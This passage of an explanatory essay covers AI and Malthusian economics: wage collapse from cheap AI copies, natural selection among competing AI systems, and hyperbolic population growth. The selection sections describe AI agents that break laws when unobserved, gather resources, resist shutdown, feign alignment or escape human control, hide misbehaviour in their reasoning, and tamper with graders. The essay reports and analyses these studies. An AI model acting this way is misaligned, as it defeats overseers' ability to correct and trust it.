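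Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in the part of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. If machine substitutes for people are cheap, regulation is light and property rights are secure, wages fall to about the price of the substitute and owners of capital receive all the income. He also warns that if this income is shared through a common fund that every new person or copy can draw on, the groups that multiply fastest will take a growing share until everybody is poor. This doesn't happen if whoever creates a new person or copy has to provide for it. A basic income for humans alone would be much safer than one that every new AI copy could claim.

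### Three ages of labour

Korinek compares the Malthusian age, the industrial age and the age of AI, and describes each with a production function, F, that turns inputs into output. T stands for land, and the other letters mean the same as before.

| Age | Output | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A·F(T, L) | People multiply on limited land until wages reach subsistence |
| Industrial | Y = A·F(K, L) | Capital multiplies faster than people, and wages rise about twentyfold in advanced countries |
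| AI | Y = A·F(K, L + M) | Machines multiply and do the same work as people, so labour loses its scarcity |

The plus sign in the last row means that machines are perfect substitutes for people. Wages fall if these machines multiply faster than the factories, roads and tools they work with. If both kinds of capital grow in step, however, each worker has as much equipment as before, and the wage settles at a level that may or may not be enough to live on. Better technology could then raise that wage. Under this formula, a person can earn no more than a machine that does the same work, but neither necessarily earns very little.

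Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated how automation might affect output and wages. They treat work as tasks of differing complexity and let machines take over the simpler ones first. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation proceeds slowly, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it. If machines can do every task within twenty years, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before the last task is automated, while growth settles at 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages begin to collapse in the third year. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks still need people, and wages recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

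Korinek and Suh assumed these speeds, so their dates are not forecasts. The simulations are more useful for showing how much wages depend on the last few tasks left to automate. Wages can rise for years while machines take over most work and then fall suddenly, so rising wages during the transition would be poor evidence that people were safe.

### Barnett's forecast

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett puts back the fixed resource that Korinek's last formula leaves out. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, and Barnett means by it a technology that can replace human workers in every task. By "subsistence" he means the bare minimum that keeps a person alive, which may be lower than the subsistence income in the Malthusian model. His formula for output is

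Y = A·L^a·K^b·T^c, with a + b + c = 1

where L now counts people and copies together. The wage is what one more worker adds:

w = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·T^c

Barnett first worries that the number of workers could grow much faster than physical capital, because the world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. With exponents a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a tenfold increase in workers alone cuts the wage by 60 per cent. But Barnett points out that AGI could also help to build railways and do research. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 per cent, and a 26 per cent improvement in technology makes up the loss. He thinks it plausible that wages will rise for many years after AGI arrives.

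Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because he thinks technical progress must eventually stop. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, further growth in AI copies and capital strains fixed resources such as land and energy. The owners of AI systems might bid up the price of land for computer hardware until a person could no longer earn enough to buy food. Wages could keep falling until they only covered the energy needs of a copy, which Barnett expects to be lower than a person's for the same work.

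Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and roughly two in three before 2125. He calls these figures guesses, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer people. His long-run argument does little to support either date. With the exponents above and no technical progress, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billionfold before the fixed resource cut wages by 90%. The resource would reduce wages sooner if producers found it hard to use less land or energy, which would effectively raise its exponent. Otherwise, the forecast for 2045 depends mainly on how fast copies multiply compared with other capital and technology.

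Current data can't settle the matter, because no existing system replaces people in every task. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes the evidence so far as mixed, though payroll records show early-career employment falling in the jobs most exposed to AI.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people would still have well-paid work even if AI did everything better. Noah Smith, an American economics writer, makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, a gigaflop of computing power (a unit of processing speed) can produce $1,000 of value when used for a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the gigaflop could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, and the human doctor has no other work that valuable.

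If the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something she does less well. Using the AI as a doctor therefore wastes money, even though it is five times as good at the job. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine because the work she gives up to practice it is worth less than the work the AI would give up. Smith adds that if AI made society extremely rich, customers might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

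The example works because there is only one gigaflop. If anybody could add another for $1 an hour, companies would meet the demand for engineering worth $2,000 and medicine worth $1,000, then keep adding gigaflops until the last one earned about $1. A patient could then buy the AI's appointment for $1. An hour with the human doctor is worth a fifth as much, so the equivalent amount of AI service would cost 20 cents. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might earn her only 20 cents an hour.

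Barnett and Korinek object to the argument because the principle sets no minimum on what either side earns from trade. Korinek says the terms on which people trade with machines could get much worse, as they did for horses when engines took over their work.

Smith answers that no amount of computing power would make the principle irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, which keeps raising the value of AI's best uses. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that demand for computing power rises faster than its cost falls. But higher demand also gives companies a reason to build more hardware, and unless something prevents them, they will keep building until the price of computing power is again close to its cost of production. Human wages depend less on the value of the best uses than on the value of the least valuable use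 that still gets a gigaflop.

Smith accepts most of this. He argues only that good jobs are possible, and says they require a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Computing power could be such a limit, because people don't need it to think. But people do need energy, so if energy were the limit, the owners of AI might bid up its price until others could not afford fuel or food. Smith doubts that energy would be the only bottleneck. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, even though energy prices have hardly changed.

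When he republished the essay two years later, Smith added that it could be read as a case for limiting data centres, so that AI never uses too much of the land and energy people need. A legal limit would create the scarcity his argument depends on. It would also hold back output, so a government that wanted to protect incomes would have to compare it with letting AI expand and taxing its owners.

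### Byrnes's trilemma

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) why economists can reach opposite conclusions about AGI from equally respectable principles. When the number of workers rises, people eventually find new and useful things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product rises, producers eventually make more of it, and experience brings the cost down. AGI is both a worker and a manufactured product. The first principle implies that the chips, electricity and robots AGI needs will stay expensive because its labour is so valuable, while the second implies that they will become cheap.

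According to Byrnes, the price of AI labour depends on whether supply or demand grows faster. When the price is high, manufacturers can make huge profits by producing more chips and robots, and when it is low, AI entrepreneurs can make huge profits by finding new work for them. Each process drives the other, and Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. This conflicts with a third principle, that no economy grows so fast. His trilemma is that nobody can consistently hold all three principles.

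The trilemma casts doubt on whether Smith's condition would hold. If computing power stays scarce enough to keep human wages high, anyone who can make more of it will earn a fortune. It can then stay scarce only if demand grows even faster than production, which would take an extraordinary boom, or if some barrier keeps new producers out. Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour at today's prices. He bases this on how much calculation a human brain does, but admits that nobody knows, since no such system exists.

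One reader pointed out that both principles can hold in some sense, because prices are relative. A chip might cost as much as its work is worth and still cost a tiny fraction of the economy's total output. Human wages might then buy more manufactured goods than today while falling far behind the incomes of people who own machines. The risk of hunger depends more on how much food and housing wages will buy than on their share of the economy.

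### What changes if people own something

When AI copies drive wages down, people can become rich or starve, depending on what they own. In the example with land, total rent rose from 100 to 1,000 when the copies arrived. If the 100 people own the land equally, each person's income rises from 2 (a wage of 1 and rent of 1) to 10.1 (a wage of 0.1 and rent of 10), which makes them about five times as rich. A person without land receives only the wage of 0.1.

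Hanson expected most people to gain, because if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent money to uploads, their income from capital would more than replace their lost wages. He advised readers to diversify and governments to tax copies and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed the question with Hanson, wrote in *What the Future Holds* that their views were close, with people living well above subsistence and a far larger number of intelligent machines earning only enough to subsist.

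*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a short forum post, goes further and argues that fierce competition among AI systems is good for their customers. Cheap copies make services cheaper, which makes people richer as long as they keep their property. The post concedes that none of this matters if AI systems kill people and take what they have.

Jobs that only people can do don't remove the need for capital. Byrnes observes that if people earn money only by serving one another, and spend much of it on things AI systems make, their combined wealth steadily drains away. For such jobs to last, at least some people need another source of income, such as dividends, a state payment or charity. But if everybody had a secure income like this, it would matter much less whether they could find a job.

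How much land would be worth is less certain than the example suggests. There, land is an input to production, so every additional worker makes it more valuable. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, examines a different case, in which people want land or a good location for its own sake and divide their spending between that and goods that machines make ever more cheaply. Let R be the economy's total resources apart from land and E the amount people spend on automated goods. Then

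total rent = (β/γ)·(R − E)

where β measures how much people value land and γ how much they value using the remaining resources directly. Rent moves in the opposite direction to spending on automated goods.

If R = 100, β = γ, and people spend 40 on automated goods, rent is 60. Suppose automation then halves the price of those goods. If people buy the same quantity as before, they spend 20 and rent rises to 80. If they buy twice as much, they still spend 40 and rent stays at 60. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40. Cheaper AI therefore raises rent only if people spend less in total on what it produces.

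Song also works out how much of the land each person would use. With equal weights on land and direct consumption, each person uses a share of the land equal to the average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. A person with 1 per cent of the other purchasing power and no land uses 0.5 per cent of the land, while someone who also owns 1 per cent of the land uses 1 per cent. Making land ownership more equal usually narrows the gaps in use, but it can widen them if the people with the most land had the least other purchasing power.

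Owning computing hardware doesn't guarantee a lasting rent. In one version of the model, better technology keeps increasing what a fixed stock of hardware can produce, and the rent on it almost vanishes. The rent persists if there is a hard limit on the hardware's output and people want more than that. A legal cap on data centres could therefore protect wages while enriching those who already owned one.

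Song's results are a guide to what to measure rather than a forecast. The model does not focus on wages, and all its numbers come from simulations. The derivations were done with extensive help from generative AI tools and still need a final manual check. The model also assumes that only people buy land. If companies bid for the same land to house AI copies, as Barnett expects, rents could rise even when the model predicts they would fall.

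### Energy and materials

Copies are also physical, so they cannot multiply without limit. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, makes this point using ecological economics. He imagines an economy with extremely advanced technology and almost no regulation. Technology might let this economy replace one scarce material with another or recover minerals scattered in the environment, but both would take energy, so the separate shortages would become a single shortage of energy. Nuclear fusion might relieve that shortage for a while, but waste heat would eventually warm the planet, and the faster the economy grew, the sooner this would happen.

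These limits could give human workers a reprieve. People are made of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines contain materials that are becoming harder to obtain. If intelligent machines turned out to be costly to build and run, employers might still prefer people for jobs that don't require much strength or intelligence. But Pueyo expects employers in such an economy to pay only what a worker needs to survive.

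The cost of the machines is hard to estimate. Hanson calculated that an upload with a body seven millimetres tall and a computer built from molecular parts could use about 16 watts to think about 260 times as fast as a person. That is 0.06 watts for each person's worth of thinking, compared with about 100 watts for a human body. Nobody has built such a computer, and Pueyo notes that the power needed to simulate a brain on present hardware is an obstacle.

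Data centres still use a fairly small part of the world's energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world total. Much of this was for work other than AI. The 415 terawatt-hours equal an average of 47 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the roughly 800 gigawatts that eight billion people get from food.

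If data centres' electricity use doubled every eighteen months, as output does in Hanson's growth model, after about 33 years it would equal all the solar energy that reaches the Earth. More efficient computers could delay this, and higher energy prices would slow the growth long before then. Still, an economy growing at Hanson's rate would soon meet the kind of fixed resource that Malthus's argument requires, unless its output came to depend much less on energy.

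Pueyo questions Bostrom's argument that in an enormously rich economy even a tiny fraction of total income would be a fortune, because this depends on what the income can buy. If most of the growth is in online services while food still depends on limited land and energy, the price of food could rise along with the economy. A tiny share of total income would then buy only a tiny share of the food. He points to the role of biofuels in recent famines, when crops were used for fuel while people went hungry.

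He also doubts that owners of capital would be safe. In his thought experiment, firms compete to grow, mainly by reinvesting their earnings. A firm that pays dividends to households has less to reinvest than one that pays nothing, so firms without human owners, or owned only by other firms, would gradually displace the rest. This assumes that governments don't intervene, though shareholders would have strong reason to demand that they do. If he is right, owning shares would protect people from falling wages only as long as the law required firms to pay dividends.

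## Natural selection among competing AI systems

The firms in Pueyo's thought experiment displace their rivals without anybody planning it, and AI systems could displace one another in the same way. If some versions attract more money and hardware than others, and later versions inherit the traits that helped them do so, those traits spread. This is natural selection, an idea that Charles Darwin reached partly by reading Malthus.

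### From Malthus to machines

Darwin read Malthus's essay in the autumn of 1838 and saw that competition for food could change a species. Animals have more young than the food supply can support, so many die before they breed. If the survivors differ from the rest in some way that their young inherit, the next generation will resemble the survivors. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin called this struggle the doctrine of Malthus applied "with manifold force to the whole animal and vegetable kingdoms", because animals can neither grow more food nor choose to delay breeding.

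*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, traces perhaps the first published comparison between biological and technological evolution to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1860. Three years later, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. In it, he described the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life and predicted that machines would one day rule over people as people rule over horses and dogs. He thought machines might treat us kindly because they would depend on us for their existence, but he ended by urging people to destroy every machine.

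In the chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), the novelist George Eliot has two friends argue about whether machines will always need people to build and feed them. Trost is confident that they will. The narrator replies that a machine might one day find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by splitting or budding. The narrator argues that natural selection "must" then "drive men altogether out of the field", and that people would already have grown feeble from having too little to do.

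Readers of *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a forum post that reprints the chapter, disagreed about what the chapter's age implies. One argued that if a Victorian could raise the worry, people who now think disaster likely cannot be relying much on the details of modern machine learning. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci's belief in flying machines does not show that the Wright brothers lacked technical reasons for theirs.

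In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that we can use natural selection to predict some traits of future AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them. He compares this to predicting eclipses, which people did before they fully understood gravity.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. If successors inherit a trait perfectly, its average level z̄ changes in each generation by

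Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution in general.

Suppose half the AI agents on a market never break the law, and the other half break it when they expect to get away with it. For every successor a law-abiding agent leaves, a lawbreaking agent leaves 1.2. Counting lawbreaking as z = 1, the covariance between lawbreaking and fitness is 0.05 and mean fitness w̄ is 1.1, so the lawbreakers' share rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in one generation. If they had started at 1 per cent, they would become the majority after 26 generations. Twenty-six generations would take more than six centuries in a human population, but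 about two years if companies replaced their agents every month.

AI systems already vary, and Hendrycks expects them to vary more as armies, companies and individuals adapt them to their own purposes. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and smaller developers often imitate those companies, so the industry will probably explore only a small part of the range of possible systems. The first AI to surpass people may therefore be a close descendant of today's commercial models, shaped more by its training than by a long period of selection among rivals. This argument applies less to later systems, because anyone with access to a model can easily vary its instructions, tools and goals.

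AI systems inherit traits in a loose sense, because developers copy and modify models and reuse their designs and training data. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue that this differs from inheritance in nature. Animals change mostly through small accidental variations passed from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers introduce changes deliberately, borrow improvements from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Hendrycks replies that selection requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. He is right about the minimum condition, but borrowing and redesign make it harder to predict the outcome from animal evolution.

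Some systems clearly spread faster than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which developers constantly revise and users adopt or abandon. Chrome's features attracted so many users that Microsoft rebuilt its own browser on the same technology. All three conditions therefore hold for AI systems to some degree, but they also hold for browsers, and selection among browsers has not produced software that seeks power. Whether selection is dangerous depends on which traits help a system spread.

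### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene for sparing those cubs would soon become rare, even though lions do not intend to spread their genes.

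He imagines companies that give AI agents goals like planning a marketing campaign and rules like "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options and usually does better, so competitors have to match it or lose business. Managers stop checking agents that have made no mistakes for months, and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire staff. An agent with more resources is better at its job, and one that runs essential operations is hard to switch off, so both kinds tend to last. The surviving agents gather and keep resources, even though nobody designed them to.

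This route to resource-seeking AI avoids some of the objections to instrumental convergence. Gallow's doubts concern the plans that an agent with random desires would choose, whereas Hendrycks's argument does not require the agent to understand why resources are useful. Competition could also make generosity harder to sustain. If AI copies multiply until each earns only its running cost, a copy that gives away even 1 per cent of its income can no longer cover that cost, unless somebody rewards it for the gift.

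Animals sometimes help one another, mainly when they are related or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people from AI systems that surpassed them at everything. He compares adding people to a group of such systems with adding toddlers to a jury.

He argues from history that developers have repeatedly given up safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and far more versatile, but nobody could read its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that competition can favour systems that people understand less well, but not that it favours systems that take resources for themselves.

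Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness hides part of this gap. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts as selfish AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Systems that are selfish in this sense will very likely spread, but many of them would be no more dangerous than ordinary office software. To establish that AI threatens human survival, Hendrycks needs to show that selection favours systems that deceive people, resist shutdown or take what people need.

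### Breeding and wild selection

Boudry and Friederich object that developers choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Domestic animals, which Darwin discussed at the start of the *Origin*, show that intense competition to reproduce need not produce aggressive animals. Farmers may not breed a bull that attacks its handlers, even if it would have done well in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, but they deny that a competitive market amounts to the same thing.

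Two computer systems illustrate the distinction between natural selection and breeding. Tierra is a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets them a goal, and they have evolved parasites, deception and arms races. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and tests the new versions. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes it as breeding because people choose the coding tests that largely decide which agents produce successors.

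Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, find the comparison with breeding too comforting. They point out that farmers select animals for traits that don't affect the farmer's control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could weaken the developers' control. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess computers for skill have not made them harder to control. But chess computers can only make chess moves, so they are weak evidence about systems with wider powers.

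They also note that once a company has released a model for anyone to copy, users may select for engagement, speed to market or skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that selection by many people in a market is still breeding, as it was when countless owners bred dogs for different purposes. He compares the resulting harms to those of cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive for profit. This is a fair correction to the claim that nobody is in charge, and it suggests a remedy, since governments can change what is profitable. But it does not make the products safe, because companies that compete for customers select for what sells.

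Competition may favor safer AI systems. Boudry cites the policy writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed developers to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files. They have less protection against faults they cannot see, and Hendrycks warns that developers may reward systems for appearing useful or for telling users what they want to hear. Boudry observes that companies retrain models that deceive people, which currently makes deceptive models less likely to spread, but companies can correct only the deception they detect.

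Even feral AI might not be fatal. Müller and his colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to eradicate it would favour the versions best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks such selection is likely, but expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. One of his readers adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits their ancestors were bred for, so AI that escaped might stay fairly docile for some time. Boudry concedes that his expectation would be wrong if a single rogue system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

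### A model of people and AI evolving together

Butler hoped that machines would be kind to people because the machines depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this hope with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their AI population consists of instances, each with a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that inherit the same pattern of behaviour form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either acts in an aligned way and uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, or acts in a self-directed way and uses all of its resources to replicate. The inherited pattern is f, the share of a lineage's instances that act in an aligned way.

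In most cycles, a self-directed instance leaves m successors. But with probability p, a shock such as a flaw in shared software hits all the instances at once, and they need help to recover. People help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Human help is worth h_H successors, and the lineage's own ability to recover is worth h_A.

| | Average successors after a shock | Successors in a normal cycle |
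|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m |

The lineage's long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of its growth in each kind of cycle:

I(f) = p·log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p)·log[m(1 − f·c)]

The logarithm matters because growth compounds, so a lineage that grows a thousandfold and then loses every instance is extinct. Aligned behaviour works like insurance. It slows growth in normal cycles but brings more help after a shock. If s is greater than one half, the share that gives the fastest long-run growth is

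f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. When people help all instances equally, f* is zero. An AI population can therefore depend on people completely and still evolve no tendency to benefit them, because selfish lineages receive the same help.

Human population growth depends on how AI systems behave and how numerous they are:

human growth = γ + Λ·[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

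Here γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ measures the benefit of aligned activity, β₋ measures the harm of self-directed activity, and Λ rises with the number of AI instances per person. If Λ can never exceed Λ_max, people need an aligned share above

f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max) / (β₊ + β₋)

to keep growing however numerous AI becomes. If Λ has no limit and self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good, f_req is one third. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, selection then gives these results:

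| Accuracy of human help, s | AI's own recovery relative to human help, h_A/h_H | Aligned share, f* | Human population in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Grows |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 | Grows |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 | Declines towards zero |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | Declines towards zero |

The declines depend on the assumption that the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help. When the aligned share is 0.24, selection still preserves some behaviour that benefits people, but too little to save them.

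The conditions that protect people can also weaken. If AI systems can invest in their own recovery, selection switches abruptly from favouring aligned behaviour to favouring self-reliance once that investment becomes productive enough. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect if people can provide only a fixed amount of help. Human help is then like land in Malthus's argument, and each instance's share shrinks as the population grows. Needing this help limits an AI population's growth, but a population that can grow without it keeps expanding, and the aligned fraction eventually falls to zero. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits when somebody else does it.

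If an AI population cannot recover without human help, and that help disappears as the human population shrinks, the AI population cannot drive people to extinction. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, such a population harms people until too few remain to repair it. The AI population then collapses, and the human population recovers.

When AI can recover from shocks without human help and people's ability to help grows with their numbers, chance can decide the outcome. In one simulation, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI growth enough for people to flourish. In another with identical starting conditions, only one shock occurred in that generation, and the human population declined. Across 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the aligned share rose above the threshold f_req within ten human generations 52 per cent of the time.

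These results all exclude rewards in normal cycles. Suppose people also reward an instance with extra resources worth a fraction B of its normal output, with the same accuracy s. Selection favours complete alignment if (2s − 1)B is at least c. When c is 0.10, the reward must be at least about 11 per cent of normal output if s is 0.95, and at least 50 per cent if s is 0.6.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not recover alone. The aligned share exceeded f_req in 2.4 per cent of combinations without rewards and in 36.4 per cent with rewards of 20 per cent. Nobody has measured the parameters, so these figures are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that the results are pessimistic largely because the model leaves out payment, the main reason companies copy AI systems today. The model also assumes that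 self-directed activity harms people. In a working market, an AI whose only goal was to multiply might do best by selling something useful, if customers could tell what was good for them.

The model treats breeding as a penalty in which people block a fraction π of the replication of any instance they judge to be self-directed. A lineage can obey, accept the penalty, only look aligned (which Lo and Zhao call display), or replicate outside human control (which they call escape). In their example, aligned behaviour reduces growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 and escape by 20, and people misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of unrestricted growth.

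| Penalty, π | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A harsher penalty hurts honest systems that people misjudge, and systems that only pretend to comply overtake them.

Something similar has happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. They also cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case involved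 competition over many generations, but both weaken Boudry's assurance that developers can simply breed deception out.

Good behaviour that people have bred into AI may fade once people lose control over its replication. If they also stop directing help towards aligned systems, and alignment reduces growth by 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value within 50 cycles. The change is much slower if people keep directing help towards aligned systems and AI still needs that help. In three simulated cases of this kind, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to settle near its long-run aligned share, or at least three centuries at two cycles a year.

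## The 1960 population equation and forecasts of runaway AI growth

Some forecasts of runaway AI depend on speed rather than selection. If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. The human population grew in a similar way for about two thousand years, growing faster as it became larger. In 1960, three members of an electrical engineering department in Illinois calculated when this trend would make the population infinite.

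### An equation with a date in it

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their calculation in the journal *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people were different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hunger and danger. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, and the curve that best fitted the estimates was

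N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the population is infinite.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date, rather than the constant twenty-five years Malthus described. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the 67 years.

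The typical error of the fit was only about 7 per cent. The exact day, which was also von Foerster's birthday, means little because the margin of error was five and a half years either way. He and his colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death", though according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not believe the population would really become infinite. He wanted societies to hold their numbers steady, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

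For 1960, the denominator is 66.87^0.99, or about 64, which gives 2.8 billion people. For 2020, it is 6.87^0.99, or about 6.7, which gives 27 billion.

| Year | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But its growth rate had already fallen behind. In the 1980s it was about 1.8 per cent a year, while the equation required 2.4. Anyone who checked only the totals would have missed this for some twenty years. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date, and Geekweek's *Data zagłady ludzkości wyliczona 66 lat temu* (2026) cites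 United Nations projections of a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084.

### More people, more inventions

Von Foerster and his colleagues explained only loosely why growth should speed up. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined the Malthusian model with the assumption that everybody has the same chance of inventing something. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

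In the Malthusian equilibrium, the population L is proportional to A^(1/α), where A is technology and α the importance of land. If α is one third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Now let g stand for each person's inventiveness, so that technology grows at the rate g·L. The population then grows at the rate

growth rate of L = (g/α)·L

More people produce more inventions, the inventions produce more food, and the food supports more people. Because the growth rate is proportional to the population, the population follows a hyperbola over time.

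Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. If growth had kept accelerating at that pace after 1960, the population would have become infinite around 2023, close to the date in *Science*. The oldest figures are poor, and Hanson (2000) notes that the estimates for dates before 10,000 BC never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and have no cited sources. But Kremer found almost the same relationship when he used only the data after 200 BC. Hanson also reads the long record differently, as a few eras of steady exponential growth with abrupt jumps between them.

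To rule out the possibility that technology sped up by itself and increased population as a result, Kremer compared regions that lost contact with one another when the ice melted around 10,000 BC and the sea covered the land between them. If population drives invention, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500, and they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas had 0.36, with cities and calendars, and mainland Australia had 0.026, with a population made up entirely of hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. The chance that five regions would fall into this order at random is 1 in 120.

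Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had most of the plants and animals suitable for domestication, which Ashraf and Galor used to explain early differences in technology. The simplest version of Kremer's model also predicted a population density for the Americas that was less than a sixth of the estimated density. The evidence supports a link from population to invention better than it supports the exact shape of the curve.

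### Why growth slowed

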